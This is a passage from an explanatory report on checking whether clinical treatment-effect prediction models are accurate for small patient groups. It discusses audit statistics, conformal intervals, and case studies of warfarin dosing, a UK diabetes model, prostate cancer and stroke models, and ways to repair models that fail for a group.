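If the model misses 20% of cases overall, and a group accounts for 5% of all cases but 10% of the missed ones, the model misses 40% of the group's cases (20% × 10% ÷ 5%). The researchers can estimate parts of this formula using data from all patients, and can use other hospital records to learn which kinds of patients belong to the group. In simulations, their estimates varied less than those from an older method, which sometimes produced no estimate with 200 patients.

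Wastvedt and colleagues' estimates rely on the assumption that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, group membership is unrelated to the untreated outcome. They report that the estimates held up in simulations that broke this assumption, but they were auditing a risk model. Making the equivalent assumption about treatment effects would mean presuming that problems like the unrecorded enzyme variant don't exist, when an audit ought to find them.

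In their intensive-care study, Xu and colleagues fit a risk model to the Caucasian patients. They then use the Asian patients to estimate only how their risks differ from that model, with a correction for the model's errors. This approach needs less data from the small group, but the estimated difference for cardiac arrest still depends on 27 Asian patients.

### Adding patients from health records

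Hospital records might contain many more patients with kidney disease than any trial. With 20,000 of them, half on the drug, the 95% interval for the drug's effect in this group would shrink to about ±1 point. But doctors chose who got the drug, and the resulting confounding may be worse in one group than in others, as in the earlier example of poorly insured patients, where the bias was 3 points.

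Suppose the same thing happens here and the drug does nothing for patients with kidney disease. The records would show a benefit of about 3 points, so the model's prediction of 5 would look only 2 points too high. With a 3-point limit, the model would more likely than not pass the equivalence test, although its true error is 5 points.

Auditors can look for such bias by benchmarking, which means comparing the records with a randomised trial. Comparing only the overall effects will miss it, because a 3-point bias in 5% of patients shifts the average by just 0.15 points. Comparing the effects within the group again relies on the 500 patients in the trial, which gives only about a 13% chance of detecting the bias. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) describes several more refined comparisons, including some that automatically search for groups where the trial results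 and the records differ. It also cites proofs that a trial can validate results from records only to a limited extent.

De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups*, developed a test that looks for bias in many kinds of patients at once and tolerates small amounts of it. The analyst first fits an effect estimator to the records, which gives a predicted effect τ̂(x) for each kind of patient. In a trial with two equal arms, every participant then gets a score:

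- Treated: 2Y − τ̂(x)
- Untreated: −2Y − τ̂(x)

Among participants of any one kind, the 2Y and −2Y terms average out to the true treatment effect, so the scores average zero if the records are right. A single score is extremely noisy, so the test multiplies the scores of pairs of participants and gives more weight to pairs with similar characteristics. If the records are biased for some kind of patient, those patients' scores tend to have the same sign, so their products tend to be positive. Biases in opposite directions don't cancel out, because the product of two negative scores is also positive.

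The analyst repeats the test, each time allowing for a larger error in the records. The smallest allowance that the test doesn't reject is a lower bound on the largest bias in any group. If this bound exceeds a critical value, such as the bias that would fully explain away the effect of interest, the analyst discards the conclusion drawn from the records.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues applied this to the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone therapy after menopause in both a randomised trial and an observational study. In 2002, the trial's overall result suggested that the therapy raised the risk of coronary heart disease, and prescriptions fell around the world. Most of the heart problems had occurred in older women, and too few had occurred in younger women to show clearly how the therapy affected them. Observational studies had suggested a benefit, which guidelines now accept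 for women under 60 who are within 10 years of menopause.

A bias of 0.32, on the scale used in the analysis, would have explained away the benefit in these younger women. The new test gave a lower bound of 0.25 on the largest bias, which is below 0.32, so it didn't reject the observational study. A version that compared only average effects gave a lower bound of 0.11. Tests that tolerated no bias rejected the study.

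This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the observational result was sound. The 0.25 is only a lower bound, so the true bias could be above 0.32. A test with little power gives a low bound, so small trials make records look more trustworthy than they are, just as small audits do for models.

The test also assumes that, for patients with the same characteristics, the true effects are the same in the trial and the records. It can't detect bias in patients whom the trial excluded. In partly simulated data from 64,000 online shoppers, the test worked well when the biased group made up about 14% of the data, nearly three times the share of the kidney patients in the example. De Bartolomeis and colleagues warn that the test can perform poorly when a small trial records many characteristics.

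### Can the model's own uncertainty serve as a warning?

If an audit can't determine how accurate a model is for a small group, wide uncertainty intervals around its predictions might still warn doctors to be cautious, but these intervals can also fail in particular groups. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the intervals for models that forecast the progression of Alzheimer's disease, using data on 400 people in one study and 658 in another. The models predict outcomes rather than treatment effects, so the researchers could count how often the intervals contained the later measurements.

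Conformal prediction sets the width of a model's prediction intervals from its past errors. For a 90% target, the intervals are made wide enough to cover about 90% of the errors in patients who weren't in the training data. This guarantees 90% coverage on average across all patients, but not within each group. In one study, the intervals covered only 83% of visits by patients with more severe dementia. Forecasts for these patients had more large errors, so intervals set for everyone were too narrow for them. More data with the same mix of patients wouldn't change that.

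Setting the intervals separately for each group works poorly for small groups because they have too few past errors. With n past errors, the widest interval the data can support reaches the largest one. A new patient's error is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1, so this interval covers the new patient with probability n/(n + 1). A group therefore needs at least 19 past errors to reach 95% coverage. For patients with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, separate intervals with a 95% target covered only 58% of visits.

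Population-wide intervals fell short of their coverage target in 44% of the high-risk groups examined, and separate intervals did so in 71%. These percentages overstate the problem because Zhong and colleagues counted any coverage more than 1 percentage point below the target as a failure. Some groups had about 45 visits. With that few visits and a 90% target, even intervals whose true coverage is 90% would fail almost half the time by chance.

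The averages are better evidence. Population-wide intervals fell short by an average of 6.1 points in groups defined by genetic risk or disease severity (95% interval 3.3 to 8.9), and by 0.0 points in groups defined by age, sex, race or education (−1.9 to 1.7). Although the second average is zero, some of those groups had shortfalls, including one of about 5 points in people aged 80 and over.

Zhong and colleagues corrected most of the failures by setting each group's intervals separately, using a larger pool of held-out patients, and never letting them be narrower than the population's. For patients with more severe dementia, coverage rose from 73% to the 95% target. It stayed near 91% for those who also carried the risk variant, a group with only about 12 past errors to use. Intervals for treatment effects could fail for the same reasons, but researchers couldn't count the misses the same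 way.

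## What have checks of real models found?

Researchers have tested models that help doctors treat blood clots, diabetes, prostate cancer and stroke. The tests had different aims, partly because the models predict different things. Of the four, only the diabetes test compared predicted and observed treatment effects within ethnic groups, as a subgroup audit does.

| Decision | What the model predicts | Data used in the test | Question the test can answer |
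|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin dose | The dose a patient will need | A randomised trial of dosing with and without genetic information | Does using the genetic model help or harm Black patients? |
| Diabetes drug | Blood sugar on each of two drugs | UK health records | Are the predicted effects right on average in each ethnic group? |
| Prostate cancer treatment | The risk that the cancer will spread or kill | Five randomised trials | Are risk predictions as accurate for African American men as for others? |
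| Aspirin after a stroke | The effect of aspirin | Two randomised trials | Do the predicted effects hold up in new patients at all? |

### Warfarin dosing

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose is hard to find. Some patients need 0.5 mg a day, while others need 60 mg. Too little leaves a patient at risk of clots, and too much can cause serious bleeding. Doctors start with an estimate and adjust it using the INR, a blood test that measures how slowly the blood clots. The usual target is an INR between 2 and 3.

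Part of the variation in warfarin dose is genetic. The gene CYP2C9 codes for an enzyme that breaks down warfarin, so patients with a slow version need less. A second gene, VKORC1, codes for the protein that warfarin blocks. *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing* (Kimmel, French and colleagues, 2013) tested whether adding these genes to a dosing algorithm would keep more patients in the target range.

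A warfarin dosing algorithm predicts the dose a patient will eventually need, which doctors can later observe. It is not a treatment-effect estimator, because it doesn't predict how much warfarin will improve the patient's health. The trial is still relevant because it randomised patients to have their doses set with or without the genetic information, so it directly measured what happens to each group when doctors follow the model.

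The COAG trial enrolled 1,015 patients at 18 US centres, 27% of them Black. For the first five days, half the patients got doses from an algorithm that used clinical and genetic information, and the other half from one that used only clinical information. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew the dose for the first four weeks. The main outcome was the share of time each patient's INR spent in the target range, from day 4 or 5 to day 28.

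| Patients | Number analysed | Time in range with genes | Time in range without genes | Adjusted difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 955 | 45.2% | 45.4% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |
| Black | 255 | 35.2% | 43.5% | −8.3 (−15.0 to −2.0) |
| Not Black | 700 | 48.8% | 46.1% | +2.8 (−1.0 to 6.6) |

Black patients did clearly worse with gene-guided doses, and other patients may have done slightly better. These differences cancel almost exactly (0.27 × (−8.3) + 0.73 × 2.8 = −0.2), so the overall result suggests that the genetic information made no difference. Over the 24 days or so of measurement, a loss of 8.3 points is about two fewer days in the target range. Black patients with gene-guided doses were also more likely to have an INR above the range, which raises the risk of bleeding.

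The difference between Black patients and others seems unlikely to be due to chance, although Kimmel and colleagues accept that it could be. The interaction test gave P = 0.003. The trial report contains four such tests, and a Bonferroni correction for all four raises the P value only to 0.012. The researchers had also planned the comparison in advance and expected a difference.

The size of the loss is much less certain. With 255 patients, the standard error is about 3.3 points, so the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 9 points or more. Significant results from comparisons with this little power tend to exaggerate the true difference. The trial also can't show whether the worse INR control harmed anyone, because only 14 patients in the whole trial had major bleeding in the first four weeks, and nine had a clot.

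### The variants that the warfarin algorithm omitted

The gene-guided algorithm used two variants of CYP2C9 (*2 and *3) and one of VKORC1. *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* (Asiimwe and Pirmohamed, 2022) explains that other slow versions of the CYP2C9 enzyme (*5, *6, *8 and *11) are important in Black patients but almost absent in people without African ancestry. In one study of Black patients that it cites, *5, *8 and *11 made up about 11% of all copies of the gene, while *2 and *3 made up 3%. An algorithm limited to *2 and *3 would have missed almost four in five of the copies of these five variants.

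The algorithm also left out rs12777823, a variant close to CYP2C9. Its frequency is 25% in people with African ancestry, so about 44% of them carry at least one copy. Black patients with this variant need up to 12.7 mg less warfarin a week. The variant is also common in other populations but doesn't change the dose they need, so researchers could only have discovered its importance by studying people of African ancestry.

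These omissions resemble the earlier example of the unrecorded enzyme variant. The algorithm included an adjustment for Black patients, but the same adjustment for all of them can't distinguish those who carry the missing variants from those who don't. The algorithm's equation came from a different set of 1,015 patients, 83% White and 15% Black.

A likely reason that adding genetic information made dosing worse is that a test for only *2 and *3 classifies many Black patients with a slow enzyme as normal. The gene-guided algorithm then gives them the higher dose suited to a normal enzyme. The clinical algorithm also had no information about the missing variants, but it gives these patients a dose closer to the average. This explanation would fit the high INRs in the trial, but COAG can't confirm it because patients weren't tested for the missing variants.

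### Later evidence on warfarin

A larger US trial, GIFT, tested gene-guided dosing in people aged 65 and over who were having a hip or knee replaced. Among the 1,588 patients analysed, gene-guided dosing raised time in range by 3.4 percentage points and lowered the combined rate of major bleeding, very high INR, clots and death by 3.9 percentage points. Only 102 of the patients were Black, and the difference in their time in range was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −8.9 to 9.4. This result is compatible with no effect in Black patients, and also with a loss as large as the one in COAG.

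Averaging the two trials' results for Black patients, weighted by precision, gives a loss of about 5 points (interval −10.7 to −0.1). The calculation is rough because GIFT's patients were older and all having surgery. It suggests that gene-guided dosing that omits those variants probably makes control worse for Black patients, though by less than COAG alone implies.

Other trials add almost no evidence on Black patients. A European trial that found a benefit from gene-guided dosing had five Black participants out of 455. Asiimwe and Pirmohamed counted 10,046 participants in randomised trials of gene-guided dosing algorithms up to July 2021, of whom 416 were Black. Two-thirds of those Black participants were in COAG, and no trial had recruited in sub-Saharan Africa. Asiimwe and Pirmohamed also describe an international prescribing guideline that advises against gene-based dosing for African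 Americans whose test covers only the *2 and *3 variants.

Underrepresentation doesn't always cause this kind of failure. *Machine Learning for Prediction of Stable Warfarin Dose in US Latinos* (Steiner, Giles and colleagues, 2021) tested a widely used, published warfarin algorithm on 1,734 Latino and Latin American patients. The algorithm came from an international consortium in which fewer than 1% of patients were Latino. The algorithm's predicted dose was within 20% of the dose the patient actually needed for 47.9% of the Latino and Latin American patients, compared with 45.8% of the consortium's own patients.

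Genes probably explain the difference. More than half of the Latino patients carried the VKORC1 variant that the algorithm measures, which gave it useful information about them. The result is weaker evidence than a trial because it concerns only the accuracy of predicted doses, in patients who had already reached a stable dose. It is also weaker evidence about Latinos in the US, because more than three-quarters of the patients were recruited in Brazil and Colombia. Still, a group's share of the training data seems to be a poor guide to how a dosing model will perform for that group, and it may be better to check whether the model omits something that matters in that group.

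### A diabetes model across four ethnic groups

The UK diabetes model estimates treatment effects to help doctors choose between SGLT2 inhibitors and DPP4 inhibitors, two classes of drug for type 2 diabetes. SGLT2 inhibitors make the kidneys pass more sugar into the urine, and DPP4 inhibitors help the body release insulin after meals. The model predicts a patient's long-term blood sugar after six months on each drug from five routine measurements (current blood sugar, age, body mass index, kidney function and a liver test). The predicted effect is the difference between the two predictions.

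The model's developers had too few patients from ethnic minorities to check it separately for them. Güdemann, Young and colleagues (2025) ran that check in *Validation of an algorithm for selection of SGLT2 and DPP4 inhibitor therapies*, using records from 960 other UK general practices. They identified 145,556 times a patient started one of the drugs, including 6,663 in Black patients. After they removed cases with missing data or changes in treatment, 97,487 remained for the blood sugar analysis, including 4,189 in Black patients.

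They first checked the outcome predictions for each drug in each ethnic group. For every combination, they compared three versions of the model:

- the original predictions
- the original predictions plus a constant, which is the average gap between observed and predicted blood sugar
- the original predictions multiplied by a slope, plus a constant, which can also correct predictions that vary too much or too little between patients.

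The researchers kept the original model unless a more complicated version fitted significantly better. The more complicated versions were a form of recalibration, which corrects the model's output without changing the rest of the model. The tests did not lead the researchers to change the slope for any group. All four groups needed a constant for DPP4 inhibitors, and White patients also needed one for SGLT2 inhibitors.

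The table gives the corrections in mmol/mol. A correction of −3.0 means that patients' blood sugar ended up 3.0 lower on average than the model had predicted. Güdemann and colleagues report the corrections and the average predicted advantage after correction. The other two columns of results were calculated from those figures.

| Group | Drug starts analysed | Correction for DPP4 | Correction for SGLT2 | Original overestimate of SGLT2's advantage (calculated) | Average predicted advantage of SGLT2 before correction (calculated) | After correction |
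|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 77,329 | −1.6 | −0.9 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| South Asian | 13,606 | −2.6 | None | 2.6 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Mixed or other | 2,363 | −2.6 | None | 2.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Black | 4,189 | −3.0 | None | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 |

For White patients, the original model underestimated how well both drugs worked, so the errors partly cancelled when it calculated the difference between them, leaving an error of 0.7 (1.6 − 0.9). For Black patients, it underestimated only DPP4 inhibitors, so the full error of 3.0 carried over into the predicted difference. The model therefore overestimated the advantage of SGLT2 inhibitors about four times as much for Black patients as for White patients. The correction removed five-sixths of the average advantage it had predicted for Black patients.

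An error of 3.0 mmol/mol could change many recommendations based on blood sugar. Any Black patient whose original predicted advantage on SGLT2 inhibitors was between 0 and 3.0 would be predicted to do better on a DPP4 inhibitor after correction. The researchers used 3 mmol/mol as one of their thresholds for a clinically relevant difference. Doctors also consider that SGLT2 inhibitors cause more weight loss and protect the heart and kidneys, so a wrong prediction about blood sugar wouldn't always lead to the wrong drug.

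Chance is unlikely to explain an error this large. The typical gap between a Black patient's predicted and actual blood sugar was 15.5 mmol/mol. With 2,780 starts on DPP4 inhibitors and 1,409 on SGLT2 inhibitors, a gap of that size gives the overestimate a standard error of about 0.5 mmol/mol and a rough 95% interval of 2 to 4 mmol/mol.

The decision not to correct the SGLT2 predictions for Black patients is less well supported. If those predictions were off by 0.9, as they were for White patients, an ordinary test at the 5% level would have had only about a 60% chance of detecting the error with 1,409 starts. If the researchers missed such an error, the original model overestimated the advantage of SGLT2 inhibitors for Black patients by 2.1 instead of 3.0, and the corrected model underestimates it by 0.9.

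### How accurate is the corrected diabetes model?

Güdemann and colleagues conclude that the corrected model is accurate in all the major ethnic groups. They sorted each group into tenths by predicted effect, then compared the average prediction in each tenth with the observed difference between patients on the two drugs, adjusted for characteristics such as age and kidney function. The predictions generally matched the observed differences, although South Asian patients in the tenth with the largest predicted advantage for SGLT2 inhibitors seemed to benefit more than predicted.

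The paper describes no separate set of patients for checking the corrected model. If the researchers fitted and checked the corrections on the same patients, part of the agreement was guaranteed, because adding the average error back to a set of predictions always makes their average correct in the same data. The comparison across tenths is still informative because the researchers didn't adjust how much the predictions varied between patients. Reusing the data probably makes little difference to the averages, since each correction is a single number estimated from hundreds or thousands of patients.

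Precision is a bigger problem. A tenth of the Black patients contains about 278 starts on DPP4 inhibitors and 141 on SGLT2 inhibitors, so the observed effect in that group has a 95% interval of about ±3 mmol/mol, compared with about ±0.6 for White patients. The check could therefore miss errors in some Black patients that are as large as the average error it had just corrected.

The model may still exaggerate the advantage of SGLT2 inhibitors for Black patients with a large predicted advantage. Among patients with a predicted advantage of at least 5 mmol/mol, the observed advantage was 6.2 in White patients and 6.3 in South Asian patients, but only 3.1 in Black patients. However, these differences are not adjusted for who got which drug, and their printed intervals look unreliable. The interval for White patients runs from 5.8 to 10.4 around an estimate of 6.2, when a difference between two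 large groups should have an almost symmetrical interval.

The paper's main result also seems to contain a misprint. It gives the average predicted advantage of SGLT2 inhibitors in Black patients as 0.6, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 1.7. The corresponding intervals for the other three groups are symmetrical, and a symmetrical interval with the same upper limit would run from −0.5 to 1.7, so the lower limit is probably missing a minus sign. The preprint, *Validation of a treatment selection algorithm*, contains the same figures, so the error may predate publication. The printed interval implies that SGLT2 inhibitors are better for Black patients on average, while the likely correct one is compatible with no difference between the drugs.

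The remaining problem is that doctors chose the drugs, and a larger sample would not solve this. Patients who started SGLT2 inhibitors were four years younger on average than those who started DPP4 inhibitors and had higher blood sugar. Of the SGLT2 group, 44.5% had already taken at least four drug classes, compared with 12.7% of the DPP4 group. The researchers could adjust for these differences but not for unrecorded ones. For example, if Black patients on DPP4 inhibitors took their tablets more regularly than other patients, the correction would partly reflect that rather than the drug's effect.

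Some evidence supports a real difference in response between ethnic groups. Earlier analyses of randomised trials found that DPP4 inhibitors lower blood sugar more in Asian patients than in others. Adjusting for deprivation also barely changed Güdemann and colleagues' results. The trial evidence offers less support for the correction for Black patients, which is the largest. The original model had performed well in randomised trials that compared the two drugs directly, but those data didn't establish how well it worked in each ethnic group.

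The analysis also covers only people who stayed on the drug without changing their other diabetes treatment and who had an eGFR, a measure of kidney function, over 45. The blood sugar analysis left out about 37% of the drug starts in Black patients, compared with 32% in White patients. A doctor could reasonably prefer the corrected model to the original for a Black patient in UK general practice. But the check doesn't support that choice for the 78-year-old woman in this report's first example if her eGFR is below 45.

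### Prostate cancer: accurate risks are not accurate benefits

Artera, a US company, sells a prostate cancer test that combines clinical information with digital images of a patient's biopsy. The test's prognostic models predict outcomes by estimating the risk that the cancer will spread or kill the patient. Another model predicts whether he will benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiotherapy.

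Imaging Technology News' *Multimodal AI Shows No Evidence of Bias in Prostate Cancer Study* (2025) describes a study, led by the oncologist Mack Roach, that tested the prognostic model on 5,708 men from five randomised trials, 948 of them African American. The study found nearly identical accuracy for African American men and others. The article also says that doctors can use the company's test to learn whether a patient is likely to benefit from a particular therapy. However, the study tested only predicted risks, so it does not show whether predicted benefits are equally accurate for both groups.

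An earlier version of the analysis, *Prostate cancer risk in African American men* (Roach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), covered 5,624 men, including 932 African Americans. For each one-standard-deviation increase in the model's score, the rate of cancer spread was 1.4 times as high among African American men and 1.6 times as high among the others. The score may separate high-risk from low-risk men slightly less well among African Americans, or the difference may be due to chance. About 5% of the men had cancer that spread within five years, which is only about 47 African American men, although longer follow-up would add more.

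The check was probably also too lenient, because the developers had built the models on data from the same five trials, so many of the men may have been in the training data. A model can perform equally well for two groups in its training data but better for one of them in new patients.

Even with a perfect result, doctors would not know who benefits from hormone therapy, because a man at high risk may gain nothing from it. The therapy can cause hot flushes, weaker bones and muscle loss, so it is worth avoiding in men who won't benefit.

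Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, tested the model that does predict this benefit. They trained it on men from two trials, one in which everyone had hormone therapy and one in which nobody did. That is a weak basis for estimating a treatment effect, because the men in the two trials could have differed in other ways. But they made no further changes to the model before independent statisticians tested it on a third trial, which had randomly assigned 1,594 men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy.

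| Model's prediction | Men | Cancer spread within 15 years, radiotherapy alone | With hormone therapy | Reduction in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to benefit | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 10.5 (5.4 to 15.5) |
| Little or no benefit | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.5 (−2.8 to 3.7) |

This is strong evidence that the model can find men who benefit more than others. The 10-point difference between the two reductions is more than three times its standard error, and randomisation rules out confounding as the explanation. The result doesn't prove that the other 1,051 men gain nothing, since a reduction of 3 points would also fit the data.

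These results are for all the men together, and a breakdown by race would probably be inconclusive. If African American men made up 17% of the trial, as they did of the five trials combined, there would be about 270 of them. If the model predicted a benefit for a third of them, each arm would have about 46 such men, and the standard error of their observed benefit would be about 6 percentage points. Even if hormone therapy helped these men as much as it helped others, the trial would have only about a 40% chance of showing a significant benefit for them.

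Doctors therefore have good evidence for predicted benefit in the trial's population as a whole, and some evidence that predicted risk is similarly accurate for African American men. Neither study tested whether hormone therapy works equally well in men whose biopsies and clinical records look the same, so doctors would have to assume this to conclude that predicted benefit is also accurate for African American men.

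### Stroke models that failed before anyone compared groups

The prostate cancer model worked in a new trial, but the 17 methods that Chen and colleagues tested on stroke patients mostly failed even in patients from the same trial. The data came from the International Stroke Trial, with 19,435 patients at 467 hospitals in Europe and elsewhere, and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial, with about 21,000 patients in China. Both trials randomly assigned patients to early aspirin or no aspirin, so confounding could not explain a failure.

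The researchers trained each method on a random two-thirds of a trial and tested it on the rest. The table shows results from the international trial for death or dependency after six months. A c-for-benefit of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a negative calibration score means that predicting the overall average effect for every patient would be more accurate than using the method's predictions.

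| Method | c-for-benefit, training | c-for-benefit, test | Calibration score, training | Calibration score, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner with random forests | 0.972 | 0.491 | 0.245 | −5.855 |
| Doubly robust learner with random forests | 0.849 | 0.496 | 0.538 | −5.362 |
| T-learner with logistic regression | 0.541 | 0.502 | 0.685 | −1.701 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.062 | −0.014 |
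| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 | 0.083 | 0.053 |
| X-learner with Bayesian trees | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.430 | 0.426 |

The T-learner with random forests had a calibration score of −5.855 in test patients, meaning that its average calibration error was almost seven times that of the overall average effect. Simple methods also failed, and the c-for-benefit in test patients was between 0.491 and 0.524 across all 17 methods. Of the 16 methods with a calibration score, 14 were worse calibrated than the overall average effect.

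Chen and colleagues conclude that no method was consistently reliable. The apparent exception, the X-learner with Bayesian trees, was the best of 16, and its ranking was barely better than chance. When they repeated the random split many times, the patients a model predicted aspirin would help and those it predicted aspirin would harm differed clearly in the training data, but not in the test data.

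The results depend partly on the treatment. Early aspirin prevents about 13 deaths or cases of dependency per 1,000 patients. If nearly everyone benefits about equally, a model has little variation to learn from, and any large differences it predicts between patients are noise. The researchers' simulations support this explanation. Some simple methods recovered the true effects when those effects varied and the formula was right, but none did when patients' characteristics hardly changed the effect.

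The test data could not have confirmed small differences. A third of the international trial is about 6,000 patients with complete data. In that many patients, the standard error of aspirin's effect is about 1.3 points, as large as the effect. Dividing the patients into groups by predicted benefit makes each group's estimate even less precise. So the study is good evidence against trusting the large differences these models predicted, but much weaker evidence about treatments whose effects vary more, such as the hormone therapy that Spratt and colleagues studied.

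Chen and colleagues also trained models on the international trial's European patients and tested them on its patients from elsewhere. Again, the models performed much worse on the test patients than on the training data. The same happened when they trained models on the international trial and tested them on the Chinese one, and vice versa.

The models failed for new patients from the same European population as well as for patients outside Europe, so the geographical test can't show that region was the cause. Without the result from the same population, the failure outside Europe might have looked like an effect of underrepresentation. Adding more patients from outside Europe might not have helped, because the models weren't reliable for Europeans either.

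Auditors who look only for gaps between groups could approve a model like this. If its ranking is no better than chance both in Europe and elsewhere, the two scores are equal. Auditors can avoid this mistake by comparing the model's predictions in each group with the simplest alternative, assuming that every patient gets the average benefit.

For aspirin, treating everyone would also be safer. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that aspirin will harm 30% of patients, and it selects those patients no better than chance. If doctors withheld aspirin from them, about 4 more patients per 1,000 would die or be left dependent than if everyone had been treated.

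## Can a model that fails for one group be repaired?

Whether a model can be repaired depends mostly on why it fails. If the training data contain enough information about the group but pooling or regularisation kept the model from using it, fitting the model differently can help. If the information is missing because nobody recorded an effect modifier or nobody in the group took one of the drugs, only new data can provide it. The easiest remedies reuse data the developers already have.

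### Giving the small group more weight

Reweighting makes the model count each patient from the small group as several patients. It targets the error from pooling. In Zhao's linear example, the model had to use a single coefficient b for a blood test that changed the drug's effect in the majority but not in the minority. If the minority's share is p and each minority patient gets a weight of γ, the best-fitting coefficient is

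b = (1 − p) / (pγ + 1 − p).

The squared error is b² for the minority and (1 − b)² for the majority. The table applies these formulas to a minority of 10%.

| Weight on each minority patient | Coefficient b | Minority's squared error | Majority's squared error | Average over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
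| 20 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

A weight of 9 equalises the two groups' errors but nearly triples the average error, because nine patients get a worse prediction for every one who gets a better one. A weight of 3 lowers the minority's error by 0.25 and raises the majority's by only 0.05.

Adding the interaction term described earlier would work better than any of these weights, because it removes nearly all of this error in both groups. Reweighting a formula that can't fit both groups only reduces the error in one group by increasing it in the other. Reweighting also adds noise. With a weight of 9 on 400 of the 4,000 patients, the data provide about as much information as 1,440 equally weighted patients.

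Causal forests can fit the groups differently, and in Zhao's simulations reweighting them raised the majority's error much less. As the minority's weight rose to about 10, its error fell, while the majority's error rose slightly and never exceeded the minority's. The formula for choosing splits may explain this. When a minority of 400 is weighted to count as 3,600, splitting it off scores as high as splitting on the evenly distributed trait X₂, so the trees start to separate the minority.

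The gains were smaller in harder cases. When the two groups' effects had nothing in common, the majority's error rose steadily with the minority's weight. With only 40 minority patients, the minority's squared error stayed above 1.5 at every weight, whereas predicting the minority's true average effect for all its members would have given 1.25. Given these results, Zhao's conclusion that the right weight always helps the minority with little or no loss of accuracy for the majority seems too strong. Developers also can't find the right weight as he did, by comparing predictions with true effects.

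### Synthetic patients

Zhao also tried adding artificial minority patients to the training data. He produced them with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one generates artificial records and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The artificial patients' treatment effects had a correlation of only 0.59 with the true ones and a squared error of 1.75, much worse than a causal forest's.

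Even so, adding them to a forest's training data reduced its error on the minority and barely changed its error on the majority. The best results came when the enlarged minority was about 0.4 times the size of the majority. With 40 real minority patients, the error on the minority fell to about 0.4, far lower than with reweighting.

The artificial patients contain no new observations, so the improvement must come from how the generator uses the existing ones. The generator learned from all 4,000 patients and may have carried over patterns that both groups share, which would make this method another form of pooling. Zhao found improvements even when the groups' effects had nothing in common, but in that test the generator had about 400 real minority patients to learn from.

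Synthetic data can't supply an effect that nobody observed. In Zhao's simulated trial, about half the minority got the treatment, so the generator had their outcomes to learn from. If nobody with kidney failure has taken drug A, a generator can still produce realistic records of such patients on the drug, but it will base their responses on patients with healthier kidneys. It will also reproduce any confounding or measurement error in the original data.

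Artificial patients can also make an estimate look far too precise. In the earlier trial of 4,000, the estimate for a group of 40 had a standard error of 3.2 mmol/mol. If analysts added artificial patients until the group was 0.4 times the majority's size, and treated them all as real, they would report a standard error of about 0.5 mmol/mol.

There is little evidence from real people. Zhao applied both methods to a job-training trial in which 14.3% of participants were 40 or older. Both seemed to improve the choice of which older people to train. But reweighting also raised the younger majority's score from about 100 to about 400. Zhao calls this increase unintuitive, and it may be noise. *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* (2025) proposes a correction for the bias that synthetic data introduce, but the correction is for studies that have too few treated people rather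 than too few members of a group.

### How much to borrow from other groups

The simplest prediction for a small group is the average effect in the whole trial. Nieser and Cochran (2023), in *Quantifying and reducing inequity in average treatment effect estimation*, calculate how well that average fits each group. If researchers have no reason to expect a larger effect in one group than another, the expected squared error for group 1 exceeds that for group 2 by

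φ²(p₂ − p₁),

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the trial and φ is the typical difference between two groups' effects. The smaller group therefore has the larger error. The paper's abstract states the opposite, but the derivation and the main text show that this is a slip.

If patients with severe kidney disease made up 5% of a trial and φ were 3 percentage points, the trial average would typically be off by about 2.9 points for them and 0.15 points for everyone else, apart from random error.

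Nieser and Cochran's remedy estimates each group's effect as a weighted average of all the groups' results, with weights chosen to minimise the estimate's expected error. In the simplest case this is a hierarchical model, except that the researchers choose φ themselves. Setting φ to zero would give every group the same estimate, and a very large φ would amount to analysing each group separately. With φ = 3 and the standard errors from the earlier blood-thinner trial, the estimate for the kidney patients would put 43% of the weight on their own result and 57% on everyone else's.

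Their advice on choosing φ contains an error. They state that if two groups' effects differ by at most c, φ can't exceed c/2. But if the difference is always either +c or −c, φ equals c. Researchers who follow the advice may pull the estimates for small groups too far toward those for the majority.

The method reduces noise. In simulated trials of 300 people, it was slightly more accurate for the smaller groups than the alternatives, including separate analyses. However, its errors were large when a group's true effect was very different from the other groups', which is the most important failure for an audit to catch.

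### Equal errors, or the lowest error for each group?

Nieser and Cochran also tested a version in which every group's estimate had to give the same weight to the group's own data. Estimates for the smaller groups were about as accurate as before, but those for the largest group were substantially less accurate. They therefore argue for aiming for the lowest achievable error in each group. They reason that in medicine everyone wants patients to get healthier, so less accurate predictions for the majority do not benefit anyone else. They make an exception for scarce resources such as donor organs.

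Zhao leaves the choice to decision-makers and gives reasons they might favour the minority, such as past marginalisation or greater vulnerability. The case for equality is strongest when patients compete for treatment, because errors can then shift places from one group to another. But equal squared errors don't guarantee a fair allocation. If a model overestimates every benefit by 0.5 in one group and underestimates it by 0.5 in another, both groups have a squared error of 0.25, but the first gets too many places.

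Aiming for the lowest error achievable with the existing data has a different weakness. A model could meet that standard and still be useless for a group that nobody recruited. Nieser and Cochran accept that only changes in data collection and funding would solve this problem.

For a treatment that isn't scarce, a sensible standard would be to make each group's error as low as possible and set a limit that no group's error may exceed. If a hospital's limit is 3 points, a model with an error of 4 points in each of two groups fails both, even though the errors are equal.

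### Correcting the model's output

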